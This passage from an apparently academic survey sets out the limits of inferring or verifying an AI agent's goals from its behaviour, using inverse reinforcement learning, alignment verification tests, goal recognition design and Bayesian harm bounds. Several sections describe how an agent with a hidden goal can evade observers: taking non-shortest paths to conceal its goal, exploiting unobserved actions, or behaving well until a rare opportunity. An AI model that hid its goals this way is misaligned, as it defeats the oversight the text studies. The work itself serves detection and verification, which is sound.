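1/(1 + exp(0.4Φ − 1)).

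The percentage is still 73.1% if Φ = 0, but it is 4.7% if Φ = 10. It is different for every value of Φ, so the robot's behaviour under the new discount factor identifies Φ and therefore the reward.

The general proof uses the formula from an earlier section that gives the reward in terms of the policy and an unknown value function. Each environment provides its own version of the formula, and the two must give the same reward. With *n* states and *k* actions, this produces *nk* equations for 2*n* unknown values. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equations

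*w*(*s*) − γ Σ *T*(*s*′|*s*, *a*)*w*(*s*′) = *w̃*(*s*) − γ̃ Σ *T̃*(*s*′|*s*, *a*)*w̃*(*s*′)

can hold for all states and actions only when *w* or *w̃* is the same in every state. The symbols with a tilde belong to the second environment. Two identical environments fail this condition, because any *w* satisfies the equations with *w̃* = *w*. For the robot, a change of discount factor is enough. The equations require the difference in *w* between dock and shelf to equal the difference in *w̃*, and they also require 0.9 times the former to equal 0.5 times the latter, so both differences must be zero.

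Sometimes no reward fits both policies. Suppose that, with the lower discount factor, the robot chose the shelf more often when it was at the dock than when it was at the shelf. No value of Φ allows this, so the observer would have to conclude that the robot's reward had changed or that the robot doesn't choose in the way the model assumes.

Two environments are fewer than the binary search's seven tasks, but the observer must know the agent's probabilities precisely, as well as the degree of randomness λ. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in an estimated policy can have a large effect when the equations are close to degenerate. If the observer misjudges the robot's behaviour under the new discount factor by 0.1 percentage points, the inferred Φ is off by about 0.013 when that factor is 0.5 and by about 0.5 when it is 0.89.

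### Checking a goal instead of finding it

A developer may only need to know whether a system's goal agrees with the intended one, not what that goal is. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) study this narrower problem in *Value Alignment Verification* and compare the solution to a driving test. They count a rational robot as aligned in an environment if every policy that is optimal for its own reward is also optimal for the tester's.

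The test applies when the tester's and the robot's rewards are both weighted sums of the same *k* features. For each state, the tester works out how much of each feature the best action would bring in the long run, and subtracts the amounts that a worse action would bring. If the robot's weights give all these differences a positive score, the robot is aligned. Many of these conditions are redundant, so the test can be short. In one small grid world, the tester assigns 50 points to a green goal square, −1 to each white square and −50 to each blue one. Two questions are enough to verify any rational robot there. One checks that it would rather finish at the green square than visit more white squares, and the other checks that it prefers white squares to blue ones.

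The number of queries depends on what the tester can ask for.

| What the robot reveals | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| Its reward weights | 1 |
| Its reward in chosen states | At most *k* |
| The long-run values it assigns to states and actions | At most *k*(*d* + 1), where *d* is the largest number of states one action can lead to |
| Which of two courses of action it prefers | A number that grows with the logarithm of the accuracy required |
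| Its whole policy in environments that the tester designs | 2 |

Like Amin and Singh's algorithm, the two-environment test uses gambles. Suppose the tester values a state at 0.3, on a scale from 0 (the worst state) to 1 (the best), and will accept a robot whose value for it differs by up to 0.01. In one environment, the robot can stay in that state or take a gamble with a 29% chance of the best state and a 71% chance of the worst. In the other, the chance of the best state is 31%. A robot that stays in the first environment and gambles in the second must value the state between 0.29 and 0.31. The tester does this for all states at once, each with its own odds.

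Brown and colleagues prove that a robot that passes the test will be nearly optimal for the tester in every environment with the same states and rewards, even if the actions or the discount factor differ. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, it loses at most 0.2 points out of a possible 10. The tester needs to check only the two edges of the range where each value should lie, while an observer trying to identify the reward has to search for each value. An indifferent robot can still pass by breaking every tie the right way. The proof excludes this case because it divides by the difference between the robot's best and worst rewards, which is zero for an indifferent robot.

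These results assume a rational robot, and most of them also require it to report its values or preferences truthfully. Brown and colleagues show that no finite number of queries can establish exact alignment if the tester can only sample the robot's actions and knows nothing else about it. For example, a robot that tosses a coin between a good and a bad action will choose the good one twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. Approximate tests can still do well. In a driving simulation with preferences from a simulated person, a six-question test classified every reward function correctly. In a pilot study, a test based on real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

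### Goals that nobody listed

Elimination can't rule out candidates that were never on the list. Suppose a box robot gives 1 point each to heavy and near, −1 to left, and nothing for colour. In training, it takes the box with all four properties as usual, because that box scores 1 and the other scores 0. In test A, the red, heavy box scores 1 and the near, left box scores 0. In test B, the red, near box scores 1 and the heavy, left box scores 0. The robot takes the red box both times, so the observer wrongly concludes that it wants red.

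The two tests have four possible pairs of outcomes, and each pair matches one of the four listed goals, so no result could have shown that the list was incomplete. A third test could, though it would be unnecessary if the list were complete. If the red box is on the left and the blue box is heavy and near, a robot that wants red takes the red box. This robot takes the blue one, which scores 2, against −1 for the red one. All four candidates have now failed, so the observer knows to look for others.

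No finite number of tests can remove the problem completely. Moore proved in 1956 that experiments on a completely unknown machine can never single it out from all possible machines. His machines have a finite number of internal states, and each input produces an output and may change the state. However long an experiment is, a machine with enough states can behave one way until it ends and another way afterwards. For example, a machine with 101 states can take the red box for 100 trials and then switch to blue, like the robot that picks red boxes until a certain Tuesday. During those 100 trials, it behaves exactly like a machine with one state that always takes red.

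Engineers who test hardware and software against a specification deal with this by assuming that the machine has at most *m* states. They then look for a set of tests that would expose any such machine that deviates from the specification. Vasilevskii and Chow independently showed how to construct such tests, as *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) recounts. If the specification has *n* states, the size of the test set is polynomial in *n* for a fixed number of extra states, *m* − *n*. It is exponential in the number of extra states, and *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes this exponential factor as unavoidable.

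*Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) gives the worst-case length as on the order of *k*ᵐ⁻ⁿ⁺¹*n*³, where *k* is now the number of possible inputs. The limit *m* is hard to justify because one extra yes-or-no variable inside the machine can double its number of states. For a specification with 10 states and 2 inputs, the formula gives the following.

| Hidden yes-or-no variables | Possible states | Order of the tests' total length |
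|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 2 million |
| 2 | 40 | 2 trillion |
| 3 | 80 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |

Three bits of hidden memory are enough to make a complete test of this tiny machine infeasible. A language model has vastly more states than this machine if the text so far counts as its state. Tests of the model's behaviour can therefore exclude every unlisted goal only if another kind of evidence, such as knowledge of how its developers built it, makes the more elaborate candidates implausible.

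## How wrong can the best possible inference be?

Sometimes an observer cannot run the tests that would separate two goals, or cannot run them often enough. Some error then remains, however well the observer reasons. The first section judged a guess by its worst-case error over the identified set *I*. The minimax error is the worst-case error of the best guess, meaning the guess whose worst case is smallest:

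minimax error = min over *g* of max over *h* in *I* of *e*(*g*, *h*).

No method of inference can guarantee a smaller error from the same evidence.

### With unlimited data

Suppose a robot can work at a shelf or a loading bay, and always goes where it gets more points. An observer wants to know how many points the bay is worth to it. The robot chooses the bay when the shelf is worth 2 points and the shelf when it is worth 8. The observer cannot test any shelf values in between, so the bay may be worth anything from 2 to 8 points.

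A guess of 5 is wrong by at most 3 points. Any other guess is more than 3 points from one end of the interval, so 5 is the best guess and the minimax error is 3, half the interval's width. Repeating the two tests would not reduce this error.

When an identified set is not an interval, its radius replaces half the width. The radius is the smallest distance *r* for which some guess lies within *r* of every member of the set. It is at least half the distance between the two members furthest apart, because no guess can be closer than that to both.

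The best guess need not be one of the candidates. In the box robot's second storeroom, where separate coin tosses assign the four properties, guessing red has a worst-case error of 50%. The observer does better by predicting that the robot will take the box with more of the four properties, and tossing a coin when each box has two. One box has all four properties in 1/8 of pairs, one has three in 1/2, and each has two in 3/8. Averaged over the four goals, the error rates in these cases are 0%, 25% and 50%, which gives 31.25% overall. By symmetry, the error is the same for each goal, so this is also the worst case. No other rule has a lower average over the four goals, so none has a lower worst case, as long as the observer gets no feedback from the new picks.

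In the third storeroom, a robot that wants red and a robot that wants left always make opposite picks, so every prediction is wrong for one of them. The observer can do no better than toss a coin, which gives a minimax error of 50%.

### With a limited number of tests

Even goals that predict different behaviour can be hard to tell apart when data are scarce. Suppose there are two candidates, and let *P* and *Q* be the probabilities that they give to each possible record of test results. The observer names the first goal if the record falls in some set *A*, and otherwise names the second. If the first goal is the true one, the observer is wrong with probability 1 − *P*(*A*). If the second is true, the observer is wrong with probability *Q*(*A*). The two error rates add up to

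1 − [*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)].

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest value that *P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*) can take for any set of records. It is 0 if the goals predict exactly the same data and 1 if no record is possible under both. The error rates therefore add up to at least 1 − TV, which means that

the worse of the two error rates ≥ (1 − TV)/2.

Statisticians call this Le Cam's two-point method. The bound holds for every way of choosing *A*, so no analysis of the same data can guarantee a smaller error.

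Suppose one goal never leads to a forbidden action and the other leads to it in one test out of a thousand. The total variation distance (TV) for a single test is then 0.001. For independent tests, TV is at most the sum of the separate distances, so over 100 tests it is at most 0.1. The larger of the two error rates is therefore at least (1 − 0.1)/2 = 0.45, compared with 0.5 for tossing a coin without running any tests.

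The sum is only an upper limit on TV, which can be much lower. Suppose instead that one goal leads to a certain choice 50.05% of the time and the other 49.95%. They again differ by 0.001 per test, but over 100 tests TV is only about 0.008, because the difference is small compared with chance variation. Reducing both error rates to 5% takes about 3,000 tests in the first case and 2.7 million in the second. The first case needs far fewer because a single forbidden action shows which goal the system has, whereas each choice in the second is only weak evidence.

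By a similar argument, if the value of something differs by *D* points between two goals, any estimate of it has an average error of at least *D*(1 − TV)/2 under one of them. When TV is 0, this is *D*/2, as it was with unlimited data of the wrong kind. If the bay is worth either 2 or 8 points and the TV is 0.1, the bound is 2.7 points, only slightly below the 3 points for an observer with no useful data.

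### How much data a reward function takes

In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) ask how many samples an observer needs to estimate the identified set, which they call the feasible reward set. The observer can try any action in any state, and sees where that action leads and what the agent does in the original state. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. An estimated set is accurate to within ε if every reward function in it is within ε, everywhere, of some reward function in the true set, and vice versa.

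With *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps, they prove that any method that reaches this accuracy with probability 1 − δ needs, in the worst environment, an average of at least

(1/1024) × (*H*³*SA*/ε²) × (½ log(1/δ) + *S*/5)

samples. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, an accuracy of 0.1 and a confidence of 99%, this is about 7 million. An accuracy of 0.01 takes a hundred times as many. Metelli and colleagues also show that simply sampling every action equally often is enough, with a number of samples that grows at the same rate apart from logarithms. The constants are far apart, though, and in this example their guarantee for the simple method requires trillions of samples.

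One part of the proof works much like the two-goal argument. Every action but one is equally likely to lead to a good or a bad state. The remaining action is slightly more likely to lead to the good state, but the agent does not take it. The observer has to identify this action, because a correct reward has to explain why the agent doesn't take it. Telling two nearly equal probabilities apart takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε².

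Another part applies Fano's inequality to a set of possible environments that grows exponentially with *S*. If *M* candidates are equally probable and the data carry *b* bits of information about which is true, the observer picks the wrong one with probability at least 1 − (*b* + 1)/log₂ *M*. With 1,024 candidates and 4 bits, the probability of error is at least 50%.

The bound assumes that the observer already knows the agent's policy and needs samples only to learn how the environment works. Developers who test a system in a simulator they wrote already know how it works, so they can do without the samples. The samples allow an accurate estimate of the identified set but do not reduce its radius.

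Assumptions that narrow the set of possible rewards can make the inference fragile. Suppose a robot pulls a lever that delivers a red box with probability 50.01% and otherwise a blue one. Without the lever, the two are equally likely. If the reward depends only on which box arrives, the robot must like red at least as much as blue. An observer who estimates the probability at 49.99% will conclude that it likes blue at least as much as red. If the true rewards are 1 for red and −1 for blue, the closest reward the observer would accept is 0 for both, off by a full point. Metelli and colleagues prove that arbitrarily small estimation errors can cause such jumps when rewards may depend only on the state. If the observer also allows rewards for actions, a tiny reward for pulling the lever explains the robot's choice, and the rewards the observer accepts include one very close to the true one.

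An earlier paper, *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), showed that picking the right reward from a finite list requires on the order of *n* log *n* observed runs when the number of states *n* is large.

Later work deals with observers who cannot experiment. A fixed record may contain nothing about actions the agent never took, so the identified set can be impossible to learn. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes research that instead estimates two sets, one contained in the identified set and one containing it, and proves that these are the tightest such sets that can be learned. A safety claim would have to hold over the larger set, since only that one is sure to include the true goal.

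In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study entropy-regularised agents whose rewards are weighted sums of known features. The squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of observed runs. They prove that this is the best possible rate, up to logarithms, if actions have certain effects and the agent fits the model. But in their measure, errors about a combination of features count for more the more strongly that combination affects behaviour. Errors about combinations that don't affect behaviour aren't counted, so the estimate can be badly wrong about them even as the measured error goes to zero.

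*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds a similar rate for a player who has to learn an opponent's reward. For *d* actions (at least 32) and *K* interactions (at least 4*d*), there is a game in which every algorithm loses at least √(*d*/*K*)/44 of the maximum reward in the worst case. With 100 actions and 10,000 interactions, this lower bound is 0.23%, and halving it takes 40,000 interactions.

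### Tasks the observer does not choose

The binary search in the previous section needs few tasks because the observer designs each one. Someone who watches a system at work cannot choose the tasks, but Amin and colleagues show that such an observer can still limit the number of wrong predictions. In their setting, a machine observes a person and tries to act as the person would.

As before, the agent maximises θ + *R*, where θ is hidden and the observer knows the task reward *R*. Each course of action is a vector *x* of *d* numbers, such as the share of time the agent spends in each state, and its value to the agent is (θ + *R*)·*x*. The observer predicts what the agent will do. A prediction counts as a mistake if the predicted course of action is more than ε worse for the agent than the best one, and after each mistake the observer sees what the agent chose.

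The observer uses the ellipsoid algorithm:

1. Enclose all the candidates for θ in an ellipsoid, which is a stretched sphere in *d* dimensions.
2. Predict that the agent will do whatever is best if θ is the centre of the ellipsoid, *c*.
3. After a mistake, cut the ellipsoid in half through its centre and discard the half that cannot contain θ.
4. Enclose the other half in the smallest possible ellipsoid, and go back to step 2.

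The mistake shows which half to discard. If the agent chooses *x*\* and the observer predicted *x*, then (θ + *R*)·(*x*\* − *x*) is greater than ε. The observer chose *x* because it was best for *c*, so (*c* + *R*)·(*x*\* − *x*) is at most 0. Subtracting one from the other eliminates the task reward:

(θ − *c*)·(*x*\* − *x*) > ε.

Any candidate that makes the left-hand side negative when put in place of θ is therefore false.

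With one unknown number, the ellipsoid is an interval and each mistake halves it. In more dimensions it shrinks less, because an ellipsoid drawn around half of another has to bulge out past the cut. Its volume falls to at most e^(−1/(2(*d* + 1))) of what it was, a reduction of at least 4.4% for *d* = 10. The volume cannot shrink forever, because the algorithm never discards a candidate that is within ε/2 of θ in every component. Comparing the initial volume with this minimum gives a limit of

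2*d*(*d* + 1) log(4√*d*/ε)

mistakes, which is on the order of *d*² log(*d*/ε). For *d* = 10 and ε = 0.01, the observer makes at most 1,571 mistakes, even over a billion tasks. If the observer sees single runs instead of the agent's whole policy, the limit grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case every algorithm makes on the order of *d* log(1/ε) mistakes. They draw each component of θ at random and give the observer tasks that depend on one component at a time. The answer to each task depends on whether that component is above or below the midpoint of its remaining range, so any prediction has about an even chance of being wrong, and learning the answer only halves the range. At first, each round through all the components produces about *d*/2 mistakes, and narrowing the ranges to ε takes about log₂(1/ε) rounds. For *d* = 10 and ε = 0.01,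 the proof guarantees an average of at least 12.5 mistakes, which leaves a wide gap between the two bounds.

An observer can make few mistakes without identifying the goal. If every task is the same, the observer can copy the agent's first choice and never be wrong again, without learning anything more about θ, as with the box robot in training.

Amin and colleagues prove that if no possible task could cause another mistake, the centre of the ellipsoid, *c*, is within ε of θ in every component. Suppose *c* is off by more than ε in one component. With a task reward of *R* = −*c*, the observer thinks that all options are worth 0. Given two options that differ only in that component, the observer may then pick the one that is more than ε worse for the agent. But an observer who does not choose the tasks cannot make sure this task comes up. The mistake bound also does not limit when mistakes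 happen. If a system's hidden goal matters only when a rare opportunity arises, the observer may predict its behaviour correctly for years and make the first mistake when the opportunity comes.

### How long a goal can stay hidden

How soon an agent's goal becomes clear within a single task also matters. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) measures this by worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take on an optimal path before its goal becomes clear. An observer who knows the layout and the possible goals can calculate this number before the agent acts.

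In the following grid, a robot can move up, down, left or right, and its goal is to reach either A or B by a shortest path.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | | B |
| | | |
| | | |
| | Start | |

The robot can reach either goal in four steps, three up and one to the side. It can go up three times before it has to turn, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 3. If reaching A would do harm, the observer learns that A is the goal only as the harm happens.

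Keren and colleagues also ask how to change the layout so that behaviour reveals the goal earlier. Here, a wall directly above the start is enough. The robot must then step left or right first, and every shortest path to A starts with a step left. The worst-case distinctiveness falls to 0, and neither route gets longer.

This works only if the robot takes a shortest path. If it can take six steps instead of four, it can go right, up, up, left and up, which brings it to the square between A and B with one step remaining. A robot heading for either goal could have taken this route, so the goal stays hidden for five steps. The same is true without the wall, so the wall makes no difference when six steps are allowed. A system that wants to hide its goal therefore has a reason to take the extra steps. Keren and colleagues, in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, extend the measure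 to agents that take longer routes, whether by mistake or on purpose.

Gaps in what the observer can see have a similar effect. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* counts the steps an agent can take before the observed part of its path reveals its goal, and suggests where to put sensors. If no sensor covers the bottom row of the grid, for example, the observer misses the first sideways step that the wall was meant to force.

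### Acting safely without knowing the goal

An observer who cannot identify the goal can still refuse actions that would be unacceptably risky under at least one plausible goal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turn this idea into a guarantee. They compare it to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. The majority may be wrong about whether an action is harmful, but the most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk is never lower than the correct member's. The method considers only members whose theories remain plausible, because some theories fit the data badly.

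In the example of the previous section's careless box robot, which takes the wrong box one time in ten, each possible goal is a theory. The four goals started out equally probable, and after one round of tests A and B the probabilities were 81% for red, 9% each for heavy and near, and 1% for left. In the next pair, the heavy box is dangerous, and the other box is red, near and on the left. The robot will take the dangerous box with probability 90% if its goal is heavy and 10% otherwise. Weighted by the probabilities of the four goals, the overall risk is 17.2%.

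The cautious method ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.02, it keeps red, heavy and near but drops left, whose probability of 1% is less than 2% of the total. The highest risk under any remaining theory is 90%, so the observer keeps the robot away from this pair. If the observer runs both tests again with the same results, the probability of heavy falls to 1.2%. Only red then remains, and the estimated risk falls to 10%.

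The guarantee depends on how far the probability of the true theory can fall by bad luck. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never drops below δ times its starting value. This is because the inverse of this probability does not increase on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. In the example, the true goal starts at 25%, so with δ = 0.1 the chance that it ever falls below 2.5% is at most 10%. If it doesn't, the true goal always stays on the list, because α is 2%, and the highest risk on the list is never lower than the true risk.

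This result holds even when the observations are not independent. For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues prove another version, in which the observer uses the theory with the highest value of probability times predicted harm. After enough data, that theory's estimate is at least as high as the true risk, but the theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

The guarantee based on the list of plausible theories also holds if some theories can never be told apart. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when a sensor records it. As long as the sensor works, both theories fit the data equally well, and both will very probably stay on the list if α is small enough. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensor as harm, a system that follows the cautious rule can avoid tampering without learning which theory is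 true.

The drawback is excessive caution. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions with unknown rewards, where any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the run. With α close to 0, the method blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it did about as well as averaging the risk over all theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

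The theorem also assumes that the true theory is among those considered, with a starting probability above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note on an online forum, argues that this assumption brings back the original problem, because checking it means verifying that the system's theories include an adequate model of the world in every respect relevant to harm. Someone who could do that, the note argues, would hardly need the guarantee. It adds that the bound provides nothing if the assumption fails. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with independent data, the probabilities concentrate on the theories closest to the truth when the true theory is missing. But a theory that predicts ordinary data well can still be wrong about a rare harm.

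The objection is somewhat too strong, since including the true theory in a list is easier than knowing which theory is true. An observer could list every theory that a computer program can express. But a long list leaves little probability for each theory. If the true theory starts with a probability of one in a million and δ is 0.1, α has to be below one in ten million. An α that low makes the list so inclusive that it will nearly always contain some theory that predicts disaster.

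For example, the observer may start with a substantial probability that the robot will pick red boxes until a certain Tuesday and then smash them. The cautious rule then keeps the robot locked up on that Tuesday, even if the robot only wants red boxes.

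## How far does past behaviour bound what an agent will do in new conditions?

An observer who knows what an agent values may still be unable to predict its choices in new conditions, because those choices also depend on what the agent believes about the conditions. Bellot and colleagues calculate how far past behaviour narrows the range of possible choices. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer usually knows how the environment works and tries to infer the agent's goal. Here the observer can see the agent's utility in the data but doesn't know its world model, which is its own representation of how its actions affect its environment. Hidden goals are a further source of uncertainty, considered later.

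### What the agent believes

Bellot and colleagues represent both the environment and the agent's beliefs about it as structural causal models. In a structural causal model, each variable has a function that computes its value from other variables and from latent factors, which have a probability distribution. Replacing a variable's function with a constant and recalculating whatever depends on it gives the effect of an intervention, even one that nobody has ever made. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own model. This representation only describes how the agent behaves, and does not mean that a neural network contains such functions.

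An agent is grounded in an environment if it is right about the effects of its decisions there. In symbols,

*P̂*(*V* | do(*d*)) = *P*(*V* | do(*d*))

for every decision *d*, where *V* stands for all the observed variables, *P* gives the true probabilities and *P̂* gives the agent's. This is a reasonable assumption if developers trained the agent by reinforcement learning in that environment. But grounding covers only the environment as it was in training. Two world models can agree about that and disagree about what would happen if something changed.

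The preference gap between two decisions is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second, under the agent's model of the new conditions. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. The observer cannot see the gap, but can calculate its lowest value over all the world models that fit the data. If that value is positive, the agent will not take the second decision. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

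### Two models of the same patients

In the main example, an AI chooses between treatments A and B for patients whose blood pressure is at level 0 or 1. Its utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. The patients are of five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart directly. The AI is grounded, so it knows how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery follows each treatment. Someone now wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows two world models the AI might have.

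| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Treatments that work in training | Treatments that work at level 1, model favouring B | Treatments that work at level 1, model favouring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B | A |
| Recovery rate | | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

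Both models make the same predictions for the training conditions, so no amount of training data can show which one the AI has. Under the second drug, the AI will choose B if it has one model and A if it has the other.

The models must give the same predictions for types 1 and 4, because those patients were at level 1 anyway, but can differ on the other 60% of patients, whom nobody has seen at level 1. The AI may therefore expect B to cure anything from 40% of patients (types 1 and 4) to 100%, and A to cure anything from 20% (type 4) to 80%. B minus A is at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and at most 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues state this as a minimum advantage of −0.4 for B over A and −0.8 for A over B. Neither minimum is positive, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

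They give only the range, but the previous section's method also gives the best single guess, which is the midpoint, 0.2. That guess can be wrong by up to 0.6. With no data at all, the best guess would be 0 and could be wrong by up to 1. Watching this AI has therefore reduced the worst-case error by 40%, but it hasn't settled which treatment the AI will choose.

### When the observer can rule a decision out

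Theorem 1 gives the general condition. Suppose the change sets some variables *Z* to the value *z*, and the agent sees the inputs *c* before it decides. For a decision *d*, let *p* be the share of training cases with *z*, let *q* be the share with both *z* and *c*, and let *u* be the average utility in the cases with both. Write *p*\*, *q*\* and *u*\* for the same quantities under another decision, *d*\*. The agent is weakly predictable if and only if some pair of decisions satisfies

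*uq*/(*q* + 1 − *p*) > (*u*\**q*\* + 1 − *p*\*)/(*q*\* + 1 − *p*\*).

The left side is the lowest utility the agent could expect from *d*, and the right side is the highest it could expect from *d*\*. The term 1 − *p* is the share of cases in which *Z* had another value, so the data contain nothing about how those cases would have gone at *z*. The left side counts them all as failures, and the right side counts them all as successes. In the medical example there are no other inputs, so *q* = *p*, both denominators are 1, and the sides are 0.4 for B and 0.8 for A.

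If the inequality holds, *d* beats *d*\* in every model that fits. To prove the "only if", Bellot and colleagues construct two world models for the case where no pair satisfies the inequality. Both copy the training data in the cases where *Z* was already *z*. In the other cases, one model makes *d* fail and *d*\* succeed at *z*, and the other does the reverse. Both models fit all the data but favour different decisions, so a better analysis of the same data would not help.

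With no other inputs, and if the decision does not affect *Z*, the condition simplifies to

*u* − *u*\* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

The left side cannot exceed 1, so the observer can rule something out only if more than half of the training cases had the value *z*. At level 1, B cures everyone and A cures half, a difference of 0.5. That would be enough to rule something out if more than two thirds of the patients had been at level 1, but only 40% were. If the new condition never came up in training, *p* is 0 and the gap can be anything from −1 to 1. An AI system's first real opportunity to do serious damage is likely to be such a condition.

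This severe result depends on allowing hidden factors that affect both blood pressure and recovery. If the observer knew that there were none, and the AI believed this too, the patients who happened to be at level 1 would be representative of all patients. The AI would then expect B to cure 100% and A to cure 50% under the second drug, so it would choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds also tighten under the weaker assumption that a measured variable accounts for whatever hidden influences blood pressure and recovery share. Such assumptions have to come from domain knowledge, because the training data fit models both with and without hidden factors.

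### How the bounds move

Other assumptions change the range of the gap as follows. The last column is half the width of the range and is not in the paper.

| Assumption | Lowest gap, B minus A | Highest gap, B minus A | Worst-case error of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The AI is approximately grounded | −0.55 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| It has a hidden goal that agrees with the observed one at α = 0.9 | −0.64 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
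| It has a hidden goal with α = 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| It knows that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what | −1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the AI's beliefs about each treatment may be off by a total variation distance of 0.1, so it can misjudge the probability of any event by up to 10 percentage points. Bellot and colleagues estimated these limits by drawing random distributions close to the true one and keeping the most extreme results. The exact limits, −0.6 and 0.9, are slightly wider.

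The rows on hidden goals bear most directly on hidden intentions. Suppose the AI has its own idea of health and maximises that instead of the recovery that its developers measure. The number α is the lowest probability, for any treatment and blood pressure, that a patient who has recovered by the developers' measure also counts as healthy by the AI's. The minimum gap for B over A is then at least

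α × 0.4 − 1,

where 0.4 is the share of patients who were at level 1 and recovered with B. With α = 0.9 this gives −0.64. For A over B, the share is 0.2 and the minimum is −0.82.

Even α = 1 gives only −0.6, compared with −0.4 when the AI has the observed goal, because the assumption limits only how the AI counts patients who recover. A hidden goal can include everything the developers want and also reward outcomes they count as failures. If the two measures agreed on every patient in training, whether or not the patient recovered, the original range of −0.4 to 0.8 would apply, however much the measures differed later. That range already allows the AI to expect anything from patients nobody has seen at level 1.

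However, the AI's utility is now latent, so the observer needs some other basis for choosing α. A developer worried about a hidden goal is worried that α may be low, yet the bound assumes a value for it. Evidence about how training shapes goals might support a particular value. Without such evidence, the only safe choice is α = 0, which leaves the range as wide as it was before anyone observed the AI.

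The last row is Theorem 3. If the agent knows that the mechanism behind some variable has changed, but not how, its interpretation could be anything, and no training record rules out any decision. Knowing how common the inputs are in the new environment helps a little. Suppose the AI moves to older patients, and both the AI and the observer know that 90% of them are at level 1. For patients at level 1, the gap for B over A is at least about −0.55, but the gap for A over B can still be as low as −1. As the share of patients at level 1 approaches 100%, these limits approach the original −0.4 and −0.8.

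Observing the AI in several environments narrows the range, or at worst leaves it unchanged. Suppose a new hospital fixes every patient's blood pressure and diet. In training, 60% of patients had that blood pressure and 60% had that diet, independently, so only 36% had both, which is too few to rule out any treatment. If the AI has also worked in a trial that put everyone on the hospital's diet, 60% of the patients there matched on both. The observer can now rule out a treatment if recovery rates among those matching patients differ between treatments by more than 67 percentage points. Theorem 2 also lets the observer take the lower limit for one decision from one environment and the upper limit for the other decision from another.

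### Fairness and harm

Some questions about an agent's beliefs cannot be answered from its behaviour, even when conditions stay the same. Bellot and colleagues adopt a definition of fairness under which a decision is fair to a person if the AI believes the decision would have had the same expected utility had that person belonged to another group. They say that an AI "intends" to be fair if this holds for every decision and context, which is a looser sense of the word than having fairness as a reason for acting.

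The fairness gap is the expected utility had the person belonged to the other group, minus the expected utility as things are. If the observed average for people in the original group is 0.7, the gap can be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always has width 1 and includes 0, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour that the AI sees its decisions as unfair, or as close to fair. This is because each person appears in the data as a member of only one group, and any outcome in the other case is compatible with some world model. Behaviour can narrow the range under a different definition, which compares the effects of setting everyone's group membership while holding other variables fixed.

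Perceived harm is easier to bound. Bellot and colleagues define a treatment as harming a patient if it fails and the alternative would have worked. The inequality in their Theorem 6 cannot be right as printed, because it implies certain harm when both treatments always work. The proof relies on standard bounds, under which the share of patients harmed is at least the alternative's success rate minus the chosen treatment's. It is at most the alternative's success rate or the chosen treatment's failure rate, whichever is smaller. In training, A cures 40% and B cures 60%, so the AI must believe that giving everyone A instead of B would harm between 20% and 60% of patients, and that giving everyone B instead of A would harm between 0% and 40%.

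### Capable agents must have learnt how the world works

All these bounds assume that the agent has a world model. According to Bellot and colleagues, theorems support this assumption for three kinds of agent: those with rational preferences over interventions, those that adapt to many changes in their environment, and those that achieve many different goals.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, for agents that adapt, an observer can reconstruct the causal model from the agent's choices in almost every environment. The observer finds the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose an AI forecaster gets 1 point for correctly predicting rain or dry weather. A machine will make it rain with probability *r* and otherwise leave the weather alone. The forecaster predicts rain once the total chance exceeds one half. If it switches to predicting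 rain at *r* = 0.375, it must think rain is 20% likely without the machine, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

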